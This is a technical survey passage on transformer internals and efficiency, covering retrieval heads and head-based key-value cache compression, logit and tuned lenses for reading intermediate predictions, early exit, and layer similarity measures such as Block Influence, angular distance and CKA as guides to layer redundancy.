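The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies in this way. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

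Only about 3 to 6% of the heads in each model qualified as retrieval heads, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Versions of the same base model had largely the same retrieval heads, even after further training on longer texts or on conversations.

The score only measures where a head attends, so Wu and colleagues also masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total. Every model then scored below 50 on a new set of needle tests. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. The models without retrieval heads still produced fluent sentences, but their answers were made up. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's score by up to 23.1%, while masking random other heads made no significant difference. The news test matters because the heads were chosen for copying needles, so it is less surprising that they are needed for finding needles.

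Retrieval heads also mattered for mathematics problems when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because it had to look back at the question and its own earlier steps. They hardly mattered when it gave only the answer.

### DuoAttention

Wu and colleagues suggested that research on cache compression should take retrieval heads into account. Two of them, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, then did so with six others. The method of Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, gives some key-value heads a full cache and leaves the rest, the streaming heads, with only attention sinks and recent tokens. It divides the heads as follows:

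1. Give each key-value head a gate α, which starts at 1, and freeze all the model's weights.
2. Compute each head's output twice, once with the full cache and once with only sinks and recent tokens, and mix the two: α × full + (1 − α) × streaming.
3. Hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text from a book and have the model repeat them at the end.
4. Adjust the gates to minimize the squared difference between the last-layer vectors of the mixed and the original model on the passkey tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of all gates. The second term pushes every gate toward 0 unless the head needs its old tokens to reproduce the passkeys.
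5. After 2,000 steps, rank the gates. The highest-ranked heads keep a full cache, and all others become streaming heads.

Llama-3-8B has only 256 gates, so this takes a few hours on eight GPUs. The researchers kept a full cache for half of the key-value heads in Llama-3-8B and a quarter of those in Llama-2-7B, where query heads do not share keys and values. In their long-text tests, each streaming head kept 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones, so at a million tokens the streaming half of Llama-3-8B needs about 21 MB of cache instead of 69 GB.

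For Llama-3-8B, total memory, including the weights, fell by a factor of up to 1.67, and generation was up to 1.50 times as fast. For Llama-2-7B, these factors were up to 2.55 and 2.18. Both models did about as well as before on most long-text tasks, and Llama-3-8B still found information hidden in texts of a million tokens. Llama-3-70B scored 47.1% on a programming test with half its cache, against 47.9% with the full cache. H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, scored 32.1% with a cache of the same size.

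### What the discovery of retrieval heads contributed

DuoAttention uses the term "retrieval head" but defines it differently. A head qualifies if the model's output changes a lot when that head can see only sinks and recent tokens, whether or not it copies anything. In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues found that selecting heads with their gates, which an optimizer sets by measuring this change in output, worked much better than selecting them by attention patterns, as two earlier methods had done.

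The finding about head functions gave a reason to expect that a minority of heads handle most long-distance attention, though it was not used to choose those heads. Without such a minority, giving heads caches of different sizes would save little memory. The design of the reduced cache came from the study of attention sinks. If the streaming heads had kept only recent tokens, the model might well have broken down, and an engineer could have concluded that every head needs its full cache. Xiao and colleagues confirmed that the gates identify the right heads only if the reduced cache contains both sinks and recent tokens.

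The third contribution, the passkey task, follows from the idea that these heads retrieve information, but its value is less certain. DuoAttention chose heads better with passkeys than with ordinary text, where nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. However, in *Cache Me If You Can*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) changed the training method and got better results from ordinary long texts, such as books and code, without a retrieval task. Their method, PruLong, still divides heads into two kinds and chooses them by minimizing the loss on the next token, using the same random gates that Voita and colleagues had used to remove heads. With 70% streaming heads, PruLong scored 91.4 on recall tasks, compared with 95.2 for the full model and 49.2 for DuoAttention. It scored only 65.2 when trained on passkeys.

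Other methods rely directly on a functional score. HeadKV, from *Not All Heads Matter* (2024), sets the size of each head's cache by how well the head scores on examples that require retrieval and reasoning. It beat methods that give all heads in a layer the same amount of cache, especially when the cache was very small. *SGD-KV* (2026) scores heads on summarization instead and distributes memory similarly, but gives somewhat more to the early layers.

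### Against methods that ignore head function

PyramidKV keeps the tokens that the last 64 tokens of the prompt attend to most, and keeps fewer of them in later layers. It doesn't take the functions of heads into account. Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with both head-based methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, they added up the cache entries in memory over all steps, as a percentage of the full cache, and found the lowest percentage at which the model kept 90% of its score.

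| Task | DuoAttention | PruLong | PyramidKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58 | 46 | 64 |
| Re-ranking search results | 69 | 61 | 94 |
| Extracting data from web pages | 87 | 83 | 97 |
| Travel planning | 91 | 93 | over 98 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 49 | 37 | under 34 |
| Learning from many examples | 49 | 38 | under 36 |
| Questions about long documents | 60 | 49 | under 35 |
| Summarization | 63 | 59 | 49 |

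Each approach does best on four tasks, but none saves much memory on travel planning. This version of PyramidKV had an advantage because it uses the end of the prompt, which often contains the question, to choose what to discard. That presumably helps when a few passages hold the answer. DuoAttention and PruLong don't need the question in advance, because some of their heads keep the whole context.

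*KVzip* (2025) also compresses the cache without knowing the questions in advance, but it doesn't divide heads into kinds. It keeps the cache entries that the model needs to reconstruct the original text, and reports caches up to 70% smaller with negligible loss. Its importance scores are spread more evenly across heads than DuoAttention's.

### Reasoning models need different heads

As *RoCoKV* (2026) points out, models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer fill most of the cache with their own text rather than the prompt. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that DuoAttention did much worse on such models, which often kept writing until they ran out of space. The passkey task tests one act of copying, whereas a small error early in a chain of reasoning can grow with every step.

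RLKV uses almost the same gates as DuoAttention but trains them by reinforcement learning. The model writes complete solutions to mathematics problems that it could already solve, and training rewards correct answers and penalizes open gates. The heads this selects partly differ from DuoAttention's retrieval heads. In two of three models, removing the full cache from RLKV's heads did much more harm than removing it from DuoAttention's. In the third, the harm was similar.

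RLKV removed 20 to 60% of the cache with little loss, depending on the model and task. The advertised speed-up of 2.06 times is less convincing, because accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 79.4 to 73.8% at that setting. With 40% removed, accuracy was 79.6% and the model ran 1.56 times as fast. Du and colleagues call the heads that need a full cache "reasoning-critical". This label describes what happens when their cache is reduced, but what the heads compute is still unknown.

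It is also unclear whether reasoning models need a head-based method. Du and colleagues report that H2O does badly on them, but *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that H2O and a related method did very well across reasoning tasks, sometimes better than the full cache. It also found that a small cache can make the model produce longer reasoning, which cancels part of the saving.

### Heads that change with the text

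All the head-based methods so far divide the heads once and use the same division for every text, although which heads retrieve depends partly on the text. Wu and colleagues had already found that in one Llama-2 model, 12 retrieval heads were active in every test, while weaker ones were active only for certain texts or words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) masked the heads that were retrieving at a given step and had the model generate that token again. This hurt retrieval far more than masking an equal number of heads from the top of a fixed ranking.

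Newer methods therefore set the cache sizes while the model reads. *HeteroCache* (2026) gives more memory to heads whose attention shifts from place to place. *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo et al., 2026) looks at how each head distributes attention from the last 32 tokens of the prompt. It gives a small cache to heads that concentrate on a few tokens and a larger one to heads that spread their attention widely. This can reverse DuoAttention's choice, because a retrieval head that attends to one sentence needs only that sentence if the question is already known.

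ChampionKV uses no scores computed in advance and no theory of what any head does. It mostly improved on the methods it builds on, but its results against Ada-KV were mixed. Ada-KV pools the attention scores of all heads in a layer and keeps the cache entries with the highest scores. On a collection of long-text tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, Ada-KV did better than ChampionKV with the two smallest caches and slightly worse with the two largest. Ada-KV also did better at most cache sizes on two smaller models.

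## Reading a model's prediction at intermediate layers

If a 32-layer model already predicts its final choice of next word at layer 20, the remaining layers may be unnecessary for that word. Researchers check this by turning the vector at an intermediate layer into a prediction and comparing it with the final prediction. The results are easy to read, but they are less direct evidence than they seem of which layers a model could do without.

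### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the output step that GPT-2 normally performs after its last layer and applied it to the vectors in the middle of the model:

logit lens at layer k = softmax(W · norm(hₖ))

Here W is the output matrix, which produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The formula leaves out everything the layers after k would add to hₖ, so the logit lens shows exactly what the model would predict without those layers.

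The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. In its first few layers, the lens sometimes produced nonsense and sometimes a word of the right grammatical type. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens at first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and later, correctly, as "autoregressive". nostalgebraist concluded from such examples that GPT-2 forms a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and that later layers refine it.

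The same post contains an exception. GPT-2 read a text that said "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeated "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became its top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the sentence before.

### The tuned lens

A model may store a prediction in its middle layers in a different format from the one it uses at the end. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the output matrix reads the first as the score for "million" and the second as the score for "billion". If the model stores them in the opposite order at layer 10, (3, 1) means that "billion" is ahead, but the logit lens would read it as "million". If a later layer then swaps the numbers, the model outputs "billion", and that layer appears to have changed the prediction when it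 only changed the format.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the logit lens often returned the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favored some tokens over others. They measured this bias with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

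Their tuned lens corrects the format before applying the output step:

tuned lens at layer k = softmax(W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

Each layer has its own matrix Aₖ and vector bₖ. The vector supplies what later layers add on average, and the matrix translates between formats. In the example above, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would be enough. Training adjusts only Aₖ and bₖ, to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. Training takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

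The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and much lower perplexity in all the model families tested. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) measured the gain from a similar method, which fits a matrix to predict the last vector from an earlier one. With the matrix, the top token at early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2 matched the final one 28 to 45% of the time. The matrix improved the match rate by over 20 percentage points up to layer 44. In the first ten layers of a 24-layer BERT, predictions read without the matrix almost never matched the final token, while those read with it matched the final token or one of its close competitors in 8 to 52% of cases.

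A learned map could in principle do some of the later layers' computation instead of only translating the intermediate vectors. To check this, Belrose and colleagues erased one direction at a time from the vectors at layer 18 of Pythia-410M. The directions whose erasure most changed the tuned lens's prediction also tended to be the ones that most changed the model's own output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This suggests the lens uses much the same information as the model.

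The information may therefore still be present when the logit lens gives a poor reading, but an engineer can't just delete the remaining layers and keep the old output step. If the tuned lens does better, the engineer could replace those layers with its matrix, which in GPT-2 has about a twelfth as many weights as one layer.

### When a prediction settles

Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of a text as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. They expected examples that the model learned later in training to need more layers, and on all eleven tasks they report for Pythia-12B, prediction depth was positively correlated with how late the model learned an example. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the choice of lens reversed the sign of the correlation, which was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

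*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) used the tuned lens to compare different kinds of words in four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. In both, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When the models recalled a fact whose answer had several tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token took the most layers, and the rest were easier to predict once it was written. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction around layers 27, 20 and 12.

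With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. The logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens and describe the common tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has enough context. However, a lens trained to match the final prediction would also predict common tokens if the vector contained almost no useful information. The result shows that early vectors contain little information about the next token, but not necessarily that the model is guessing.

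They also tested part of this account without a lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after a replacement in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in a later layer. The model therefore determines the kind of answer partway through the stack, usually within the first half, and uses the remaining layers to choose among the options.

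### From an early answer to a redundant layer

There are three reasons why the last 12 layers may not be redundant for a token, even if the top prediction at layer 20 is the same as at layer 32.

At layer 20, nobody knows whether the prediction will change by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues found that almost 80% of the common tokens predicted at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were replaced by the end. Out of 100 predictions, about 75 start as a common token, and roughly 15 of those match the final prediction. In hindsight, those 15 seem to have needed only one layer, but at that layer they look much like the other 60, and it takes more layers to tell them apart. Early readings favor words like "the" whether or not they are right, so it is less impressive than it sounds that "the" settles by layer 5. Early exit methods therefore need a rule for deciding which predictions are safe to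 accept.

Another problem is that the probabilities can change while the top token stays the same. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its loss falls from 1.20 to 0.11, which greatly lowers perplexity. The change also affects any program that samples the next token from these probabilities. In Pythia-6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found that each layer's update, even in the late layers, pointed in a direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. This refinement is not optional, because on a multiple-choice question it includes choosing between answers such as A and C.

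The last problem is that later tokens attend to the current one. When the model processes the next token, layer 25 uses keys and values computed from the current token's vector at that depth, which doesn't exist if computation stopped at layer 20. A layer that doesn't affect the current prediction could still compute information that a later token needs, and a lens that decodes only the next-token prediction would not show this.

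### Do later tokens need the deeper layers?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level math problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update from each later layer changed:

change in layer l = ‖gₗ − g̃ₗ‖ / ‖gₗ‖

Here gₗ is what layer l adds in the intact model, g̃ₗ is what it adds when the earlier layer is missing, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l adds exactly the same thing in both cases. They recorded the largest value over all tokens and problems, because some layers might matter only occasionally.

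To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured only the tokens after it. Any change must then have passed through attention. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a clear effect on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the very top.

However, skipping a layer in the second half changed the current token's output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half, so the second half was not redundant for the current token. The logit lens showed that, from around the middle of the model, the predictions began to approach the final distribution and their top five tokens overlapped much more with the final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and that the second half mostly adjusts the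 probabilities for the next token. They consider this wasteful because most practical tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens.

In this model, attention is less of a concern than one might expect, and the probabilities are more of one. The evidence on attention is still limited. Ten math problems don't cover tasks such as finding a detail in a long document. Skipping one layer also doesn't show what happens when earlier tokens lack the whole upper half of the layers, as they might after an early exit, because the other layers could make up for one missing layer but not for forty.

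The experiment also suggested that layers in the second half depend little on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, examined such dependence directly in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. For two neighboring layers i and j, they calculated

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

which is the part of layer j's update that appears only if layer i has run first. Relative to the length of layer j's whole update, it grew from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest available stage of training to 0.52–0.80 at the end. They extended the calculation to groups of up to six layers. Removing the joint part always raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same length. Trained layers therefore don't just make independent corrections. This is compatible with the results for Llama, at least in Pythia-410M, where the joint computation was concentrated in the earlier layers.

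### Do harder problems use more layers?

Gupta and colleagues say that models use more depth for harder predictions, but Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more depth for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues averaged the positions of the layers that influence later tokens, weighting each layer by its influence. This average did not increase with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. In a simple arithmetic problem, the tokens for later steps also did not stay important into deeper layers, though one would expect them to if the model solved one step and then used the result in the next.

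The two findings can both be right because they concern different things. One is about the layer at which a noun becomes the top prediction, which depends on how predictable the noun is. The other is about how a model computes an answer, and whether it uses more layers to solve a four-step problem than a two-step problem. A model could run the same procedure on every problem and still settle on "the" at an earlier layer than "Einstein".

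Csordás and colleagues suspect that deeper models do the same kind of work as shallower ones in smaller steps. They trained linear maps between every pair of layers in two Qwen 2.5 models of different depths, the only pair they tested, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also finds that the average layer changes the vector less in deeper models. The smaller steps still have some value, since among 132 open models the deeper ones tended to score higher on a set of standard tests, even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for width.

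### Differences between model families

Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all showed the division into two halves. The division was weaker in Qwen 3, and the 32-billion-parameter version differed in how its early layers worked. They seemed to collect information without building much on one another's results from earlier tokens. At around layer 40, the model began to combine this information across tokens, and almost all the preceding layers mattered for that step. Its late layers still had less effect on later tokens. Removing the second half of a model because it mostly refines predictions would be riskier here.

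Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared predictions at intermediate layers with the final predictions on science, math, programming and general knowledge questions. In Llama 2 7B, the two became similar gradually and fairly early. In Llama 3 8B and several Qwen models, most of the increase in similarity came near the final layer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the intermediate scores resembled the final ones from early on, but the ten highest-ranked tokens kept changing.

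Wei and colleagues interpret the late increase as a sign that newer models have fewer redundant layers. But they applied the output matrix directly to the intermediate vectors, as the logit lens does, so some of the difference could come from the format of those vectors. Their results for Qwen2-7B are especially hard to interpret because its intermediate scores had little or even negative similarity to the final ones through most of the model. The tuned lens can also mislead. In Llama 3 8B, it suggested that the model had narrowed down the possible answers later than the replacement experiment indicated, partly because its candidates still included "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative".

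## Similarity between layers as a measure of redundancy

A lens turns the vector at an intermediate layer into a prediction, and the choice of lens can change the result. Researchers can avoid that choice by comparing the vectors at two layers directly. If a layer returns almost the same vector it received, removing it should have little effect on the next layer. The comparison takes a forward pass on ordinary text and needs no test questions, gradients or training.

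### Cosine similarity, Block Influence and angular distance

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a·b is their inner product and the bars stand for length. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this into a score for a single layer, called Block Influence:

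BI of layer k = 1 − average over tokens of cos(hₖ₋₁, hₖ)

A layer that leaves the direction of every vector unchanged scores 0. Layers with low scores are the first candidates for removal.

Gromov and colleagues wanted to remove several consecutive layers at once, so they compared the vector that enters a block of n layers with the vector that leaves it:

angular distance = (1/π) · arccos(cos(hₖ, hₖ₊ₙ))

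The arccos converts the cosine to an angle, and dividing by π puts the angle on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). They used only the last token of each text, because its vector is the only one that depends on the whole text. They did not expect using angles instead of cosines to matter much. However, measuring blocks instead of single layers can matter. If one layer adds a vector and the next subtracts it, both layers have a Block Influence above 0, but the angular distance across the pair is 0.

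Both measures ignore length. A layer that changes (10, 0) to (20, 0) has a Block Influence of 0. This change would not affect what the next layer computes, since that layer works on a normalized copy, but everything that later layers add would be half as large relative to the stream. Men and colleagues also tried dividing the length of a layer's update by the length of its output, which gives 0.5 here. That score ranked layers almost as well as Block Influence did.

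### CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks, works on whole sets of vectors. Let each row of a matrix X be one token's vector at the first layer, and each row of Y the same token's vector at the second. After subtracting the average from every column,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars now stand for the root of the sum of all squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read this formula. The inner product of two tokens' vectors shows how alike they are at a given layer. If one long list holds these products for every pair of tokens at the first layer and another list holds them for the second, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1, and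 a value of 1 means that both layers arrange the tokens in the same way relative to one another.

CKA therefore ignores any change that preserves this arrangement, such as rotating all the vectors together or adding the same vector to each. Suppose a layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that (10, 0) becomes (0, 10). Its input and output have a CKA of 1, but its Block Influence is also 1, which is very high. Removing this layer would ruin the model because the next layer was trained on the rotated vectors, so cosine similarity is a better guide than CKA to which layers can be removed.

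Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, applied both measures to four speech recognition models. They added a third, which counts how many of an example's eight nearest neighbors are the same in the two layers being compared. All three measures showed two blocks of similar layers, though the blocks were less distinct with cosine similarity.

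### A small change of direction can be essential

Suppose the vector entering a layer is h = (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1). The output is (10, 1), which has a length of √101 ≈ 10.05, so

cos = (10 × 10 + 0 × 1) / (10 × 10.05) ≈ 0.995

and the Block Influence is about 0.005. The vector has turned by less than 6 degrees, an angular distance of 0.03. By these scores, the layer is almost useless.

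Now suppose the second coordinate records whether the sentence contains a "not", and a later layer reads only that coordinate. Removing the first layer changes the coordinate from 1 to 0, which erases all the information the later layer uses. Normalization makes the 1 smaller, and a large weight in the later layer can compensate for that, but no weight can recover the information from a 0.

Similarity scores measure the size of a layer's update relative to what is already in the residual stream. The damage from removing the layer also depends on how later layers use that update, which these scores don't measure. The gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for heads does reflect this, but computing it requires a backward pass.

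Similarity scores can still be useful. Men and colleagues removed one layer at a time and found that losing a layer with higher Block Influence generally did more damage. But a correlation across the whole model may not hold for the particular layer an engineer wants to delete.

### Where the similar layers are

Gromov and colleagues measured angular distances between layers on 10,000 texts in seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. The distances were smallest in the deeper part of the stack, so deeper layers resemble their neighbors more than early layers do. Blocks that included the last layer were an exception, with distances at or near the maximum.

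Men and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward part of the last layer is effectively part of the output step. In Llama-2-7B, deleting it raised perplexity from 7.60 to 12.35, while deleting the last layer's attention part raised perplexity only to 7.65.

The pattern has other exceptions. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the last few layers all seemed to matter, and the first-generation Qwen models had some early blocks with high similarity. In the speech models, the first block of similar layers covered about two thirds to three quarters of the stack, so many of the redundant layers came early.

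Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, found the usual pattern in more recent models. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers had an angular distance below 0.2 from the layer before. A distance of 0.2 is larger than it sounds, since it corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. An update at right angles to the residual stream would need to be 73% as long as the stream to turn it that far.

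The angle between a layer's update and the residual stream helps explain the pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that in most of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, updates pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that these layers erase some of what is there. From around the middle, layers mostly strengthened what the stream already contained. An update in the same direction as the stream makes it longer without turning it, so it adds nothing to Block Influence. The researchers warn that one update can both strengthen old information and add something new, and the angle would not show the new part.

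The share of layers that do little besides refinement seems fairly constant. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that larger models have more effective layers but about the same proportion of them. Training Qwen 2.5 models on the outputs of a reasoning model did not noticeably increase that proportion.

### Why similarity rises with depth

Much of this pattern would appear even if every layer contributed equally, as in a model whose embedding has length 1 and whose layers each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. (Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost at right angles, which makes this assumption more plausible.) By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream has length √k when it reaches layer k and √(k + 1) when it leaves. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after layer k is therefore √(k / (k + 1)).

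| Layer | Length of the stream before it | Cosine similarity | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

At layer 100, the stream has length 10 and the update has length 1, as in the example with (10, 0) and (0, 1). Yet layers 1 and 100 contribute equally to the sum that forms the model's final vector. Block Influence is almost sixty times as high for layer 1 only because the stream was shorter when that layer added its update.

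Real models start out much like this. Each layer works on a normalized copy of the stream, so at the beginning of training its update is about the same size however large the stream has become. Men and colleagues use this to show that similarity should approach 1 with depth in a model with random weights. Training could enlarge the weights of later layers to compensate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers use weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Models may partly get around this, since *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports that updates do grow with depth and suggests that a learned scaling factor in the normalization step may be responsible.

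In Llama 3.1 70B, updates grew more slowly than the stream, as expected, but the ratio of update size to stream size did not fall smoothly as it did in the imaginary model. It stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, especially in the attention parts, and rose again in the last few layers. The stream's growth can explain the high similarity of late layers, but the location of the drop must depend on something the model learned.

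### The curse of depth and a disputed fix

Sun and colleagues call the weakness of late layers the "curse of depth" and attribute it to where the model normalizes. Their best evidence comes from comparing two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalize. One normalizes the copy of the running sum that enters each sublayer, as GPT-style models do. Its deep layers were alike, and removing most layers after the first did little harm. The other normalizes the running sum itself, and its early layers were alike instead. BERT-Large also normalizes the running sum and likewise depended more on its deep layers.

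They also argue from the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input, which is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the numbers in the stream grow. If the variance of these numbers grows exponentially with depth, late layers behave almost like the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. However, their proof shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential, and it assumes that the vectors and weights are random and independent, which soon stops being true during training. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the argument with experiments on models of equal width and different depths. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective.

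Sun and colleagues' proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized copy in layer k by 1/√k. Layer 4's input is then half its usual size, and layer 25's is a fifth. This is a surprising way to strengthen late layers, since smaller inputs generally lead to smaller updates. In the imaginary model above, if updates shrink in the same proportion, the update at layer 100 falls from 10% of the stream's length to 4%. The argument for the method is that it prevents exponential growth during training. Sun and colleagues report that it lowered the loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, though it helped less when combined with scaled initialization, a common method of setting the starting weights.

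Later work casts doubt on whether LayerNorm Scaling makes late layers do more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three tests of how much a model uses its depth and found no improvement. Changing the later layers affected subsequent layers even less than in ordinary models, which suggests that computation had moved toward the early layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which promotes a competing method, trained models with up to 512 layers. At a shared learning rate, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while the ordinary design kept improving up to 256. Tuning the learning rate for each method did not prevent this. The lower loss that Sun and colleagues found may well be real, but it does not show that late layers became more useful.

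### One number can make layers look alike

In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found high similarity between layers with a quite different cause. They studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Almost all its layers were very similar, and the early ones were nearly identical even when more than 15 layers apart.

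Much of this came from a single coordinate of the vector, number 3848. Throughout the first half of the model, it had a very large value for every token, up to five times that of the next largest coordinate. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose one coordinate is 50 at both of two layers, while the remaining coordinates form a vector of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction at each layer. The cosine similarity is

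(50² + 0) / (50² + 10²) = 2,500 / 2,600 ≈ 0.96

although the layers agree on nothing except that one coordinate. If the calculation leaves it out, the similarity is 0.

Leaving out coordinate 3848 made LLaDA's layers look considerably less alike, though still more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out Llama's largest coordinate hardly changed the similarities between its layers.

The model could not work without the coordinate that made its layers seem redundant. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it during inference, accuracy on a small set of math problems fell from 83% to 0%. Asked what 16 glasses would cost, the model repeated the word "buy". Removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, to 79%.

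LLaDA and Llama have nearly the same architecture, including the normalization that Sun and colleagues blame for weak late layers, so this shared design alone cannot determine where similar layers appear. To test the effect of the training task, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their task. One was a diffusion model that filled in masked tokens, and the other predicted the next token. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the next-token model. Among the last four layers, it was 0.787 in the diffusion model and 0.829 in the next-token model. These differences are small and come from only two models. The small diffusion model also had no dominant coordinate, so the experiment cannot explain the origin of LLaDA's dominant coordinate.

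Conzelmann and colleagues interpret LLaDA's early layers as overtrained rather than undertrained, based on the statistics of their weights. That interpretation depends on a theory linking such statistics to training quality, so it is less certain than their pruning result. With half of all weights set to zero, LLaDA performed better when more weights were removed from the early layers than from the late ones, while Llama performed worse. The pruning method, Wanda, protects weights connected to large coordinates. Similarity between layers therefore still indicated which layers had many weights that could be removed, even though one coordinate in those layers had to be kept.

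### What layers compute only together

Similarity also fails to show whether one layer depends on another's output. In the example with (10, 0), suppose the later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 5 and adds the result to the first. The later layer then adds (5, 0) if the earlier layer has run and nothing if it hasn't, even though the earlier layer's Block Influence is only 0.005.

Kim and Lim isolate this joint part by inclusion and exclusion. They run both layers, subtract the result of each layer alone, and add back the original vector, which they have subtracted once too often:

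joint part = (both layers) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

In the example, this is (15, 1) − (10, 1) − (10, 0) + (10, 0) = (5, 0). For three layers, the calculation starts with the result of all three, subtracts the result of each pair, adds back the result of each single layer and subtracts the original vector. The remainder is the part that no smaller group of the layers can account for. The ratio of its length to the length of the last layer's update can exceed 1, so the ratio is not a percentage.

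This ratio grows much more during training for larger groups of layers than for pairs. For six neighboring layers, it rose from 0.02 to 0.98 in Pythia-410M and from 0.03 to 0.37 in Amber-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, it stayed near its starting level until the model had been trained on about two billion tokens. Kim and Lim leave open whether this cooperation makes a model more capable or is a by-product of learning harder tasks.

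Removing the joint part did far more damage than removing a random vector of the same length in some models, and only slightly more in others. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809 when the joint part was removed and 2.0 when the random vector was. In Amber-7B, these factors were 1.8 and 1.05. However, a random vector is a weak baseline. Among thousands of possible directions, it will mostly miss the ones that later layers use, so removing almost any piece of a layer's real update would probably do more damage.

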